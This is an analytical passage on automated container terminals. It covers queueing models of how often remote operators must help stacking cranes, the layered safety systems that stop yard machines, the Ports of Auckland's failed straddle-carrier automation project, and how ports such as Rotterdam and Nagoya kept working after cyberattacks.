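The usual measures of reliability can miss how often a machine asks for help. *Automatic Stacking Crane Performance*, Rintanen's presentation for the equipment industry body PEMA, recommends counting the average number of moves between failures. Its sample definition of a failure excludes containers displaced by wind and any exception that a remote operator can safely clear without maintenance. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know how well a crane is built, but a crane could score very well while calling for an operator several times a shift.

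A few figures from elsewhere give a rough idea of how often machines need help. The Chinese guideline says that gate systems should read at least 98% of container numbers in a run of 1,000, with people handling the rest. At a gate with 5,000 containers a day, people would handle up to 100 a day. However, this is a design target for reading numbers, not a measure of how often cranes get stuck. Robotics 24/7's *Autonomous Lift Trucks* reports that a person might drive one automated warehouse tractor up to 10% of the time, but that figure includes unscheduled deliveries as well as obstacles.

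ABB's ratio implies an upper limit on how often machines can get help. If each case takes two minutes, an operator with 7.2 seconds per move can help with 6% of moves, provided they never pause. The practical limit must be a good deal lower because requests arrive at uneven intervals.

### An illustrative queue

The numbers in this example are assumed, not measured at a terminal. One operator supervises 25 cranes, each making 20 moves an hour. Three per cent of moves need help, and each request takes two minutes to handle on average. Requests arrive at random, and both the times between them and the handling times follow exponential distributions.

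Let λ be the number of requests per hour, S the average time per case, ρ the share of the time that the operator is busy, and W the average wait before the operator starts on a case. Then:

λ = 25 × 20 × 0.03 = 15 requests an hour

ρ = λ × S = 15 × (2/60) = 0.5

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ) = 2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 2 minutes

The operator is idle half the time, but a stopped crane still waits two minutes on average. About 4% of requests wait more than ten minutes. A manager who saw only the idle time might well give the operator more cranes.

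The average wait grows faster than the exception rate because the formula divides by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. If 5.4% of moves need help, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 18 minutes. At 6%, double the original rate, requests arrive as fast as the operator can clear them, and the formula gives no stable queue.

Sharing helps a lot. Suppose two operators look after 50 cranes between them and take requests from a single queue. For two operators, the formula is:

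ρ = λ × S / 2 = 30 × (2/60) / 2 = 0.5

W = S × ρ² / (1 − ρ²) = 2 × 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67 minutes, or 40 seconds

Each operator is as busy as before, but a crane waits a third as long, because a request waits only when both operators are occupied. At 5.4%, the average wait in the shared queue is about eight and a half minutes instead of 18. This is a good reason to let any desk connect to any crane. Ueda and Abe (2022), in *Research on the Layout and Operation of Container Terminals Using Remote-controlled RTGs*, also list this benefit of remote operation: several drivers can share several cranes and even out the work. Sharing also makes breaks easier to cover.

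Occasional long cases lengthen the average wait even when the average handling time stays the same. If nine cases in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 11, the average handling time is still two minutes, but the average wait is three and a quarter minutes instead of two. This follows from the general formula for one operator, W = λ × E(S²) / (2(1 − ρ)), where E(S²) is the average of the squared handling times. *Analysis of an M/G/1 system for the optimization of the RTG performances* (2020) applies this kind of model to a terminal in Abidjan, although there the trucks form the queue and the yard crane serves them.

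The simple formulas overestimate how long the queue can get, because they treat requests as arriving at the same rate however long it is. A crane that is waiting for help makes no moves and so raises no new requests. With 25 cranes, at most 25 can be stopped at once, so too many requests lead to lost output rather than an endless queue.

A standard model for a fixed number of machines and one repairer allows for this. In the model, r is the number of requests one running crane makes per hour, multiplied by S in hours. The chance that no crane is stopped is P₀ = 1 / Σ [25! / (25 − n)!] × rⁿ, summed from n = 0 to n = 25, and the average number of cranes running is (1 − P₀) / r. The last two columns of the table come from this model.

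| Moves needing help | Wait, simple formula | Wait, 25 cranes only | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 min | 1.6 min | 3.5% |
| 5.4% | 18 min | 5 min | 11% |
| 6% | no stable queue | 6.4 min | 14% |
| 10% | no stable queue | 18 min | 40% |

The 10% case might not look serious from the control room, because the operator works steadily and clears a request every two minutes, even though about ten cranes stand still at any time. A terminal that recorded only how quickly operators cleared each request would miss this lost crane time. Such losses could be one reason some ports told GAO that automation had mixed effects on performance.

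### When many cranes stop at once

These calculations assume that the cranes run into trouble independently, but fog or heavy rain affects every camera and laser scanner in the yard, so all the cranes may start to need help more often at the same time. The operator also sees less and may take longer over each case. An operator who has 30 minutes of work per hour on an average day would have 90 minutes of work per hour if fog raised the exception rate from 3% to 6% and the time per case from two minutes to three.

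Suppose a bad software update stops all of one operator's 25 cranes at the same moment, and each needs two minutes of attention. The last crane restarts after 50 minutes, and the average wait before the operator attends to a crane is 24 minutes. Sharing operators helps when cranes stop independently, but not when they all stop for the same reason, because two operators with 50 stopped cranes also need 50 minutes.

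Large ships cause a milder version of the same effect. Henriksson and colleagues mention vessels that need 7,000 container moves in 30 hours. While such a ship is alongside, the yard cranes are all busy at once, so requests per hour rise even if the exception rate stays the same.

When several cranes need help for the same reason, it helps to deal with that cause directly instead of working through the cranes one by one. At Qingdao, one button anchors all the stacking cranes within two minutes when the wind is high, according to Kaleris' *Qingdao New Qianwan Terminal*, a supplier's case study. Terminals can also prevent some exceptions. Ueda and Abe describe signals and holding areas that keep trucks from entering a block in the wrong order, which would upset the planned sequence of moves. Terminals need people available to handle the remaining exceptions. A Konecranes manager quoted by Hughes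 suggests that crane operators could also take on planning and office work. If they can drop that work at short notice, the terminal can call on them when many cranes need help without leaving them idle the rest of the time.

Remote operators can't help a crane if the network fails, even if they are all free. Thomas Rucker, who runs operations at Manzanillo International Terminal in Panama, told Hughes that a conventional terminal that loses its software can still direct crane drivers by radio, but if an automated crane loses its connection, "you are at full stop".

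### Errors that raise no request

Every step so far depends on the crane detecting that something is wrong. If a crane makes a mistake that its software classifies as a normal move, it sends no request for help, and the remote operators, with 25 cranes to supervise, are unlikely to be watching it.

The Tianjin terminal had to plan for a case like this. Its cranes identify trucks by radio tag, and a crane could read the tag of a truck passing in the next lane instead of the tag of the truck underneath. The number would be valid, so nothing would make the crane stop. ABB's system therefore also scans the truck's shape to check its type. This should distinguish a street truck from one of the terminal's own, but presumably not from a similar street truck. A screen on the crane also shows the registration number it has read, so the driver can spot a mistake.

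A container can also stay locked to its trailer when the crane lifts it, so the truck goes up with it. A crane that measures only its own height and load may not distinguish this from lifting a heavy container. The Chinese guideline requires the crane to monitor how far the truck is off the ground and to raise an alarm before it reaches 400 millimetres. The cranes in Oman detect the problem with a laser scanner that measures the gap between the rising container and the trailer. If the gap stays too small, the crane makes an emergency stop.

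In both cases, a second, independent measurement lets the crane report an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. The guideline applies the same idea to the crane's position, using pairs of sensors that check each other. At Mawan, the crane must stop automatic running if its position signal disappears, jumps or drifts too far. The limit depends on the gap between rows of containers. If the gap is 400 millimetres, with 100 millimetres kept as a safety margin and 140 for the parts that stick out from the gripping frame, the crane may be off by (400 − 100 − 140) / 2 = 80 millimetres.

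None of these checks catches an error in the plan itself, because a crane that delivers the wrong container to the right place is still within all its tolerances. The truck driver, standing a few metres away, may be the person best placed to notice. Where trucks load at the end of a block, the guideline calls for an intercom to the control room and an emergency stop button.

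## How an automated yard is stopped, and what went wrong in Auckland

An emergency stop button works only if somebody is close enough to press it and realises in time that they need to. Automated yards therefore have several other ways to stop a machine, most of which work without a person. The Port of Auckland relied on some of these while it tried to automate its straddle carriers between 2016 and 2022. The automated carriers crashed at least twice without hurting anyone. Three dockworkers died at the port in the same period, but automated machines did not directly cause any of the deaths.

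### What can stop a machine

The sensors on the machine usually act first. *Collision Prevention at Ports & Terminals*, by the manufacturers' association PEMA, the insurer TT Club and the cargo-handling association ICHCA International, describes laser scanners that monitor two fields in the direction of travel. An object in the outer field sets off a warning or slows the machine, and an object in the inner field stops it. The more advanced systems also test themselves for faults such as a broken wire, because otherwise the controller might not be able to distinguish a failed sensor from an empty track.

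Slowing down early makes a machine much easier to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A machine that brakes at a constant rate a from a speed v stops in a distance d = v² / (2a). According to PEMA, lasers that point at a neighbouring crane should be able to raise an alarm at about 20 to 30 metres, to match the distance that cranes need to stop. Qingdao's stacking cranes have a top speed of 4.5 metres a second. To stop within 20 metres from that speed, a crane has to brake at 4.5² / (2 × 20) ≈ 0.5 metres per second squared. At half the speed, the same braking stops it in five metres.

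Protecting the container that a machine carries is a separate problem. PEMA describes software that combines the load's position with a laser profile of the surrounding stacks and keeps a virtual box around the load clear until the move ends. The scanner does not include this function, so the system integrator has to supply it in separate control software. Without that software, a terminal with excellent sensors could still let one container hit another.

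A boundary keeps people and machines apart, so it doesn't have to detect people. A fence is a physical boundary, and a geofence is a software one that stops a machine when its measured position reaches the edge of its permitted area.

People sometimes have to enter the danger area. PEMA's example is the platform on a ship crane where lashers remove twist locks. A fence surrounds the platform, and lashers enter through a light curtain, a set of beams across the opening. When a lasher breaks the beams, the crane stops hoisting. Once the lashers have finished, they leave and press a reset button to confirm that the platform is clear. The button is outside the danger area, so nobody can restart the crane while standing under the load.

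In a yard full of moving vehicles, a stop triggered by someone already inside may come too late, so workers usually request access to a zone before entering it. The control system halts the machines in that zone or sends them elsewhere, and the gate opens only when the zone is safe. The machines stay out until the worker hands the zone back.

Machines should also stop when they lose contact with the control system, as one crane did in Konecranes' radio trial.

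| Layer | What triggers the stop | Must a person decide to stop? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | An object in the scanner's field | No | Objects outside the field |
| Geofence | The machine's measured position | No | Collisions inside the boundary, or a wrong position |
| Light curtain | A person breaking the beam | No | Anyone who gets in another way |
| Access request | A worker who wants to enter | Yes | Anyone who enters without asking |
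| Lost connection | A missing signal | No | A wrong command that arrives intact |
| Emergency stop | A person pressing a button | Yes | Anything that nobody notices in time |
| Fleet suspension | A manager's order | Yes | Faults that nobody has reported or understood |

People matter more in restarting a machine than in stopping it, because a restart can kill somebody still in the lane, while an unnecessary stop only delays work by a few minutes. People also have to decide whether to suspend a whole fleet, since a sensor can't determine whether a fault could happen again in a worse place. When PEMA published its paper, national and international standards did not yet cover many of these technologies, so the number of layers in a yard probably depended a good deal on its owner.

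The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will also cover the person in the control room. It replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction published in July 2023. Autonomous mobile machines will need a supervisory function, and must not run when it is off. The function must give a supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert them to dangers that require them to step in. The supervisor can use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

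Under these rules, a supervisor responds to alerts instead of watching continuously, and the designer must ensure that the alerts arrive. Supervisors therefore need less vigilance, but unforeseen faults may still not trigger an alert. The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, but it appears to rule out restarting a yard full of machines with one click unless the supervisor can see all of them.

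### What Auckland planned

The city's council owns the port company, Ports of Auckland. The company was short of land, and in 2015 it lost a court case over extending a wharf into the harbour. In April 2016 it committed to automating part of its Fergusson container terminal, and announced the decision that August. It planned to buy 27 automated straddle carriers that could stack containers four high, while its existing machines stacked them three high. The plan would raise annual capacity from 900,000 TEU (a unit equal to one 20-foot container) to as much as 1.7 million and eliminate about 50 jobs.

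Much of this history comes from *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023), a report commissioned by the dockers' section of the International Transport Workers' Federation. The federation is a party to the dispute because it supported the Maritime Union of New Zealand in a strike and lockout at the port in 2012 and, like the union, warned against the automation plan. However, many of the report's figures come from the port's own annual reports, and these are safer to use than the report's conclusions about causes.

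The port planned to automate only half of the straddle carriers' work. Drivers would continue to serve the ship cranes, where speed mattered most, and the automated machines would handle the yard and the trucks. The port had to make the change without closing the terminal, a task its chief executive, Tony Gibson, compared to "having heart surgery while you're playing tennis". The port estimated that digging trenches, laying cables and strengthening the pavement reduced the terminal's capacity by about 20% in 2018.

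By mid-2018, 25 of the 27 machines had arrived, but they were slow. In a promotional video the port posted in 2019, the automated machines completed four container moves in the time that drivers completed 12. Tests never involved more than six machines at once, and workers told Haworth and Smith that someone had to move the idle ones now and then to stop their tyres going flat. Grant Williams, a stevedore who worked on the project, said the machines made small movements that nobody had programmed, and he thought the testing was too weak to give much assurance.

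An acceptance test lets the buyer refuse software that isn't ready. Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert who reviewed the Auckland project in 2022, found that someone had made the tests easier to pass, but he could not establish why. There may have been a good reason, since early test criteria are sometimes unrealistic, but a port should be able to explain why it eased a test.

The port declared the system live in June 2020, and the automated machines served their first ships that September.

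### November 2020: over the wall

In early November 2020 the port took the machines out of service for an urgent software fix. Published accounts don't explain the fault or how anyone found it. The machines were running again later that month when one of them, weighing about 70 tonnes, failed to turn left and drove straight over a low retaining wall.

Matt Ball, a spokesperson for the port, told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the control system had become "overloaded". The machine hit a container on the other side of the wall and stopped. Ball said that "the systems kicked in and stopped it then", but he didn't say which systems. They may have stopped the machine because it detected the impact or because it was too far from its planned route. Ball also didn't say why its obstacle detection had not stopped it before it reached the wall or the container.

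Accounts also differ on whether the machine fell over. It did according to a timeline in *Lessons in Failure*, but in Ball's account it crossed the wall, hit the container and stopped. The difference matters because a machine that falls over can hit things beside its path as well as in front of it.

Ball said the geofence around the automated area meant that nobody was in danger. It ran on a different system from the software that drove the machines, and the port had tested it to a higher standard. Separating the two is sound design, because one overload can disable both if the same program drives a machine and enforces its boundary. But the crash provides little evidence about whether the geofence would have worked, since Ball did not say that the machine had reached it.

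The port suspended all 27 machines and notified the safety regulator, WorkSafe, which began looking into the crash. Within days the port had updated the software and was testing it, and it planned to decide the next morning whether to switch the fleet back on. Ball did not mention any need for outside approval. The port was therefore diagnosing the fault, testing the fix and deciding on the restart itself, while under pressure to clear a backlog of ships.

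Ball called the crash "sort of within the parameters of what we might expect" during testing. He also said the shutdown had slowed work on trucks a little but sped up work on ships, because the port could concentrate its workers on one ship at a time. Stopping the robots evidently did not disrupt operations much, at least in the short term.

### March 2021: no robust safety case

By then a wider review was under way. After a worker died at the port in August 2020, Auckland Council asked Construction Health and Safety New Zealand, a charitable trust, to examine how the company managed its most serious risks. The resulting *POAL Independent Health and Safety Review* appeared in March 2021, when the automated yard had been serving ships for about six months.

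Its reviewers concluded that the project could not make "a robust safety case" for developing and operating the machines. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For Auckland, it would have had to cover what happens when the driving software overloads, what then stops the machine, how anyone knows the stop works, and who could be in the way. The reviewers meant that the port could not show, in a form others could check, that the machines were safe, which is different from finding them dangerous.

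The accounting firm KPMG had carried out external reviews, but these were limited in scope and not technical. A specialist had begun a "bow tie" analysis, a diagram that shows the causes of an accident on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers against each. The analysis was useful but high-level and incomplete. The board had not received enough independent technical advice to be comfortable about safety. The reviewers wanted qualified safety engineers to build a proper assurance framework, and marked this as needing immediate action. They also recommended that human-factors specialists examine the port's control rooms.

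Haworth and Smith quote the finding about the safety case but leave out the two sentences before it. There, the reviewers say they were impressed by the port's approach to automating its straddle carriers, and that the team's safety controls made it clear that safety was a priority. This praise is compatible with the finding, because a team can care about safety and install several protective layers but still be unable to show how the layers work together.

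According to Auckland Council, the reviewers did not work to evidential standards, people could contribute anonymously, and the port withheld legally privileged material. These limits make the review weaker evidence about particular events. They matter less for the missing safety case, because the port had the chance to comment on a draft and could have produced a safety case then.

### June 2021: one container into another

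At about 3 a.m. on 17 June 2021, an automated straddle carrier hit a stacked container with the one it was carrying. Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* reports that the port blamed a software fault and again credited the geofence with keeping people safe.

Craig Harrison of the Maritime Union told RNZ that a fully loaded machine of this type weighs more than 100 tonnes (*Auckland port's controversial automation system paused after another crash*, 2021). The union knew little more than that the collision had happened. The published statements don't cover whether a sensor, a control-room worker or somebody in the yard noticed it, what stopped the machine, or why the machine failed to detect the stack. Its position tracking or the software protecting its load could have failed, and the two faults would need different repairs.

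The port suspended the fleet itself, as it had in November. It still said that nobody had been in danger, but this time it admitted that "in different circumstances we believe there could be a safety risk", according to the NZ Herald. The port thought the possibility very small but would not run the machines while it remained. Harrison, usually a fierce critic, said that management had made the right decision.

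A safety case is meant to work through different circumstances. The November crash could have prompted the same question, because a machine that drives straight on instead of turning left may do so anywhere in its area. The port's public statements don't show whether it had better information in June or just less confidence after a second crash and a critical review.

Testing resumed after this suspension but normal automated operation never did, although *Lessons in Failure* describes the suspension as permanent. The port shrank the automated area, set March 2022 as a realistic date for going live, and began a wider round of tests in January 2022. In June 2022 a new board cancelled the project. In a statement reprinted in FreshPlaza's *Ports of Auckland ends automation project*, the port mentioned continuing delays and a system that did not perform to expectations. The new chief executive,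 Roger Gray, said the software had been neither stable enough nor able to run the machines as fast as the port needed.

The port wrote off about NZ$65 million, mostly for software and guidance equipment. RNZ's *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* gives this as the amount spent, but the full cost was higher because the write-off excluded the straddle carriers, which the port hoped to convert for drivers. The NZ Herald reports that the company had spent NZ$330 million on a wider terminal development to which automation was central. That total probably overstates the loss because it includes a new wharf and cranes that the port still uses. The cost of automation alone is between the two figures.

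### How much of the decline automation explains

The figures below come from Haworth and Smith, who took them from the port's annual reports. The crane rate is the number of containers a ship crane moves per hour.

| Year to June | Throughput (TEU) | Crane rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 973,722 | 35.63 |
| 2019 | 939,680 | 32.50 |
| 2020 | 880,781 | 30.82 |
| 2021 | 818,238 | 24.60 |
| 2022 | 811,565 | not given |

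Throughput fell by almost 17% over four years, and the crane rate fell by 31% over three. (The report's text gives crane rates of 35.83 and 24.8, which differ slightly from those in its chart, but the percentage fall is the same.) Ship calls fell by 37%, but the closed border probably accounts for some of that, because cruise ships also use the port.

Slow robots cannot explain the whole decline, because throughput and crane rates were already falling in the year to June 2019, before COVID and more than a year before an automated machine served a ship. Construction work is the more likely cause of that early decline, and the port gave the same explanation in its 2019 annual report. The early decline was still a result of automating, because the port had to rebuild the terminal while using it. The crane rate fell most in the year to June 2021, when the automated yard was running, the pandemic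 was disrupting shipping and the port was 50 to 80 workers short.

The automated yard took up about a third of the terminal. Between 2020 and 2022 it was usually less than half full, and sometimes only 30% full, while the manual yard was near or above its intended capacity. A crowded yard works more slowly because machines have to move more containers out of the way to reach the right one. Drivers still served the ship cranes, so the failing automation plausibly lowered the crane rate through this congestion.

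By March 2021 the automated yard had handled 80 ships and about 50,000 containers in nine months. Haworth and Smith compare this with roughly 650,000 containers for the whole port and conclude that the manual yard handled over 90%. But the 650,000 figure appears to be in TEU, which counts a 40-foot container as two, so the automated share was probably somewhat larger than they suggest. It was still small for a yard that made up a third of the terminal.

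The report's largest number needs more caution. It puts the total cost to New Zealand at more than NZ$1.2 billion, of which NZ$1 billion is the cost of late goods. Timothy Hazledine, the economist who made the estimate, assumed that each tonne loses about NZ$1 of value per hour of delay, that 3.4 million tonnes a year came in through the port, and that goods arrived five days late on average from November 2020 to April 2022. Those inputs give:

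3.4 million tonnes × 1.5 years × 120 hours × NZ$1 ≈ NZ$610 million

To reach NZ$1 billion, the average delay would have to be about eight days. That is possible, as some ships waited up to 22 days, but it isn't the report's assumption. The calculation also counts delays from every cause, including the pandemic.

### Binns, and the leaders who reject his findings

The port's new board commissioned Binns at the request of the mayor, Phil Goff, and published his report in September 2022. He examined how the company made its decisions, not why the machines crashed. According to The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022), he thought the most important flaw in the business case was its lack of analysis of IT risks.

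According to the NZ Herald, the supplier of the automation had worked for the port as a consultant since 2012 and had helped set the assumptions behind the plan. The contract contained no adequate guarantees of the software's performance, and left the port with the risk that the software would not work with the port's own systems. The board appears not to have heard about the missing guarantees. The project team had too few senior people who knew the terminal's daily work, and managers who had concerns did not take them to the board.

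These findings may also help explain the crashes. Without performance guarantees, Auckland's port would probably have had to pay for the delay itself if it had refused to put weak software into service. An experienced terminal manager on the team might also have objected when the acceptance tests became easier. Binns doesn't show that either problem led to a particular crash.

Gibson and the former board chair, Liz Coutts, reject the report. They say automation could have succeeded, and blame the pandemic and the workers' attitude. Several other former directors told Binns much the same. Haworth and Smith reply that other New Zealand ports also had COVID and unionised workforces but did not have Auckland's problems.

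That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the other ports were not trying to bring new software into service. Auckland needed specialist technicians from abroad while the border was closed, and Haworth and Smith themselves say that this set the project back. COVID could well explain some of the lost time, but not a business case approved in 2016 or a contract without guarantees. The workers' attitude doesn't explain why the software failed to turn a machine left, though better relations might have revealed problems sooner.

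Some of those who welcomed the report had a stake in its findings. Goff said it justified the council's decision to replace the port's leaders. The new board accepted the recommendations and said its predecessors had acted for the right reasons, according to RNZ's *Ports of Auckland automation project review finds poor management* (2022). Binns's more specific findings, such as the eased tests and the missing guarantees, are harder to dismiss as politics because they concern documents that either side could produce.

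### Where people were hurt

Automation was meant to make the terminal safer by taking people off the machines. This mostly worked inside the automated area, where crashes damaged only equipment and containers. But the rate of injuries that led to time off work roughly tripled outside that area between 2018 and 2021.

The clearest link is staffing. The port expected to need fewer stevedores, so it stopped replacing many of those who left, and the prospect of redundancy drove others away and deterred applicants. When the machines failed to take over the work, too few people were left to do it. The port responded with 12-hour shifts and weeks of up to 60 hours. A legal challenge by the union reduced the weekly limit to 48 hours in December 2021. The port also increased an existing bonus for the fastest 10% of workers each month. Workers didn't know how fast the others were going, so anyone who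 wanted the bonus had to work as fast as possible.

The three deaths fit this explanation to very different degrees. Laboom Dyer died in August 2018, when the manual straddle carrier he was driving tipped over. According to WorkSafe's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality*, reports available at the time showed that tip alarms, which sounded when drivers cornered too fast, were going off regularly, but the port did not act on them. The port also paid a productivity bonus but did nothing to encourage safe driving, and Dyer kept receiving the bonus even though he had set off many alarms.

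*Lessons in Failure* connects his death to pressure on drivers to make up for unreliable automated machines, but the machines' poor performance could not have added to the pressure by then. The first of them were only beginning tests in 2018 and did not serve a ship for another two years. The bonus scheme went back to the 2012 dispute. Congestion from the building work and fear of losing jobs may have added to the pressure by the time he died.

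Pala'amo Kalati died on 30 August 2020, when a container fell from a ship crane. In *Maritime New Zealand v Port of Auckland Limited* (2023), Judge Sharp sentenced the company after it pleaded guilty to two health and safety charges. A court also convicted Gibson in 2024 on a charge concerning the exclusion zone, the area around a working crane that people must keep out of. According to Courts of New Zealand's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026), he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the zone was appropriate, clearly documented and effectively enforced. The High Court dismissed his appeal in March 2026, and Maritime NZ welcomed the ruling in *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (2026).

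In the automated yard, the port had a geofence that it said it had tested rigorously, and which it used to reassure the public. Around the cranes, where people worked every day, it relied on a rule that everyone had to know and follow. Automation did not cause that weakness, but the port gave more thorough protection to the automated yard, which had fewer people in it.

Atiroa Tuaiti, who worked for a stevedoring contractor and not the port company, died in April 2022 after falling from a height on a docked container ship. The published facts do not connect the accident with the automated yard. Haworth and Smith accept that automated machines did not directly cause any of the three deaths, but blame managers who put the project ahead of safety. Stevedores in the most dangerous jobs also told the reviewers for Auckland Council that executives put profit and productivity before safety. They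 feared that reporting problems would count against them.

### What outsiders can find out

Auckland is unusually easy to study because the council owns the port, a mayor kept asking for explanations, the union had its own research, and two of the deaths led to prosecutions. Even so, the public explanation of the two crashes is little more than "overloaded" and "software fault". Haworth and Smith had good reason to quote a damaging technical report, but they cite none on either crash. A privately owned terminal with the same problems might never have had to explain them unless someone was hurt.

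There is also little to compare Auckland with. In 2021, New Zealand's ports had no shared health and safety benchmarks, and the International Transport Forum found "little robust empirical data" that automation makes terminals safer in practice. One known crash in roughly the first 50,000 containers may be better or worse than the record of human drivers, or of automated machines in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne, Los Angeles or Rotterdam. News reports from those ports could not settle the question, because they cover dramatic crashes and leave out near misses. A fair comparison would need every terminal to count collisions, near misses and emergency stops in the same way, along with container moves and the hours people spent near the machines.

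## Working without the software, and whether people keep the skill

Auckland could switch off its automated carriers because drivers were still moving most of its containers. A terminal that has replaced its drivers has less to fall back on. Fallback operation means running all or part of a terminal by hand, or in a reduced mode, when the software is unavailable. It requires machines that people can drive, a readable record of where each container is, enough trained people, and a rehearsed order for restarting.

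### Why some yards cannot go back to manual work

If the terminal operating system fails, a driver in a cab can still take instructions by radio, but an automated guided vehicle usually has no cab. Technicians can often move one slowly with a portable control or tow it away, which clears a lane but won't keep a ship supplied with containers. Someone at a desk can drive an automated stacking crane if only the planning software has failed, but not if an attack takes down the network or makes the company switch the network off.

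Dense stacks cause a different problem, because most of the containers are hidden from view. Suppose a block is 40 containers long, eight wide and five high, so it holds 1,600. A person walking around it could read the numbers only on the outer stacks, which hold 460. Without a record, finding any of the other 1,140 would mean moving containers out of the way. Even with a record, a randomly chosen container in a full stack of five has an average of two others on top of it. Straddle carriers need room for their wheels between rows, and Auckland's manual ones stacked only three high, so a driver who doubted the record could go along the row and look.

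A printed list of the yard helps only if it is recent. In the earlier example, 25 cranes made 500 moves an hour, so a list printed four hours before the failure could be wrong about as many as 2,000 containers. The terminal also has to save the list somewhere the same failure can't affect.

Working without the software also takes many more people. If one operator supervises 25 cranes, driving them all by hand takes 25 operators per shift, or 100 across four rotating crews, not counting anyone needed for the vehicles. No terminal would keep that many people in reserve, since saving their wages was part of the reason to automate. A realistic fallback for a highly automated terminal is therefore much smaller than normal operation. It might be a few cranes under remote control, used to get refrigerated containers and urgent cargo out.

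### One attack, two terminals in Rotterdam

The table compares four outages, with Rotterdam's two terminals on separate rows. Times are counted from the day of the attack or its discovery. Maasvlakte II is the only clear case of a fully automated terminal. The others mostly show how much ports depend on software even where people drive the machines.

| Outage | Automated yard machines? | What stopped | When work resumed |
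|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk 2017, Maasvlakte II | Yes | Ships, trains and trucks | Trucks after about 6 days, ships after 7 to 9 |
| Maersk 2017, older Rotterdam terminal | Not fully automated | Most or all work | Some trucks after 3 days, everything by day 14 |
| Nagoya 2023 | At one terminal of five | Trucks; ships continued late | After about 2.5 days |
| DP World Australia 2023 | At Brisbane | Trucks; ships continued | After about 3 days |
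| Transnet 2026 | No | Five container terminals | Restart after 3 days, about 70% capacity on day 4 |

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware reached the shipping group Maersk through the automatic updates of MeDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program. According to A.P. Moller - Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017), the group closed infected networks and shut down systems as a precaution at its shipping line, its freight forwarder and its port operator, APM Terminals. Some of the disruption therefore came from containing the attack. *Running a fever*, a trade-press comment by Fields, reports that about a fifth of APM Terminals' network went down.

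APM Terminals' two terminals in Rotterdam allow an unusually close comparison. On the morning of 30 June, APM Terminals' *Cyber-attack update* (2017) described Maasvlakte II as "heavily impacted" and the older terminal as having limited productivity. The older terminal partly reopened that afternoon. DutchNews' *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017) explains that it was not fully automated and its cranes worked independently, so staff could handle containers manually. At first, the terminal could accept only export containers arriving by truck, according to NL Times' *Ransomware-hit Rotterdam port terminal reopens; Few Dutch businesses claim damages* (2017).

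Fortune (2017) reported that Maasvlakte II planned to start handing over imports on Monday 3 July. HeavyLiftPFI reported that the terminal's gate was open in both directions by 5 July, and that Maersk expected to start handling ships and trains the next day, nine days after the attack. The analysts SeaIntel, quoted in MANA's *Impact of Cyber-attack on APM Terminals Less than Feared* (2017), estimated that ship work stopped for a full week.

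Meanwhile, Maersk sent services to other terminals in and around Rotterdam, according to Port Technology's *Maersk Claims Victory Over Cyber Attack* (2017). SeaIntel found that ship stays at the older APM terminal doubled to an average of three days. Offshore Energy's *APM Terminals Port Elizabeth Still Affected by Cyber Attack* reports that the terminal did not say it was fully operational until 11 July. Being able to work by hand therefore let the terminal restart earlier, but did not clearly help it recover fully any sooner.

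The comparison is good but imperfect, because the published accounts don't show how badly the malware damaged each terminal's servers or which terminal the company chose to restore first. The day after the attack, a spokesman quoted in Daily Maverick's *Rotterdam container terminal goes manual amid cyberattack* said that the company's Rotterdam terminals were open, using manual processes and handling 4,500 containers that day. That is hard to reconcile with other accounts, in which the automated terminal stood idle and the older one reopened only on the Friday. He may have been describing a plan, or a manual effort that the company soon gave up.

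Maersk estimated the cost of the attack at US$200–300 million, but the vast majority fell on the shipping line, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of stopping a terminal. SeaIntel called the effect across all 68 of APM Terminals' facilities "muted". Nearby terminals probably helped Maersk's customers more than anything staff could do by hand at Maasvlakte II. The same was true in India, where the attack closed a terminal at Jawaharlal Nehru port and containers piled up outside. *Case Study 16*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), describes how another port run by APM Terminals served as a substitute.

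### Working ships from paper in Nagoya

Nagoya's five container terminals share one terminal operating system. It stopped at about 6:30 a.m. on 4 July 2023, and an hour later its printer produced a ransom note. *中間取りまとめ①*, an interim report from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), concludes that the attackers probably came in through a remote maintenance connection. Anyone on the internet with a valid username and password could use that connection, and nobody had fixed publicly known security flaws. The ransomware encrypted all eight physical servers.

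Trucks could not deliver or collect containers for about three days, which affected an estimated 20,000 containers. But dockworkers kept loading and unloading ships, using printed instructions. The outage disrupted the schedules of 37 ships, with delays of up to about 24 hours, and reportedly no ship skipped the port. The ministry counts the continued work on ships among the things that went well, but says it was possible only because some staff had worked by hand before the system existed. It also records the view that preparing to do everything manually would be unrealistic.

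One of the five terminals, TCB on Tobishima pier, has automated guided vehicles and automated yard cranes. The ministry doesn't say how much of the manual work took place there, so we can't tell from Nagoya whether an automated terminal can load and unload a ship using paper records. But TCB was the first terminal to resume work once the system was back, so an automated yard need not be slower to restart than a manual one once the data are sound.

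Ships were probably easier to handle than trucks because a ship's cargo plan fixes the order of several hundred moves in advance, and a foreman can tick them off. Trucks arrive in no particular order, each to collect one container out of thousands, and gate staff need a searchable record to check that the driver is entitled to it.

DP World's outage in Australia had the same split between ship and truck work, though for a different reason. On Friday 10 November 2023 the company found an intruder in its corporate network and disconnected the network from the internet. By DP World's account, this also cut the communications that its terminals in Brisbane, Fremantle, Melbourne and Sydney needed for landside work. The Record's *Australian ports operator recovering after major cyber incident* quotes a company director as saying that containers still came off ships but trucks could not enter or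 leave. Full operations resumed at 9 a.m. the following Monday. Brisbane has automated stacking cranes, but the company's account doesn't show whether they fared differently from the machines elsewhere. The company had cut an outside link, not the control of its machines, and nothing suggests that people had to run the yard by hand.

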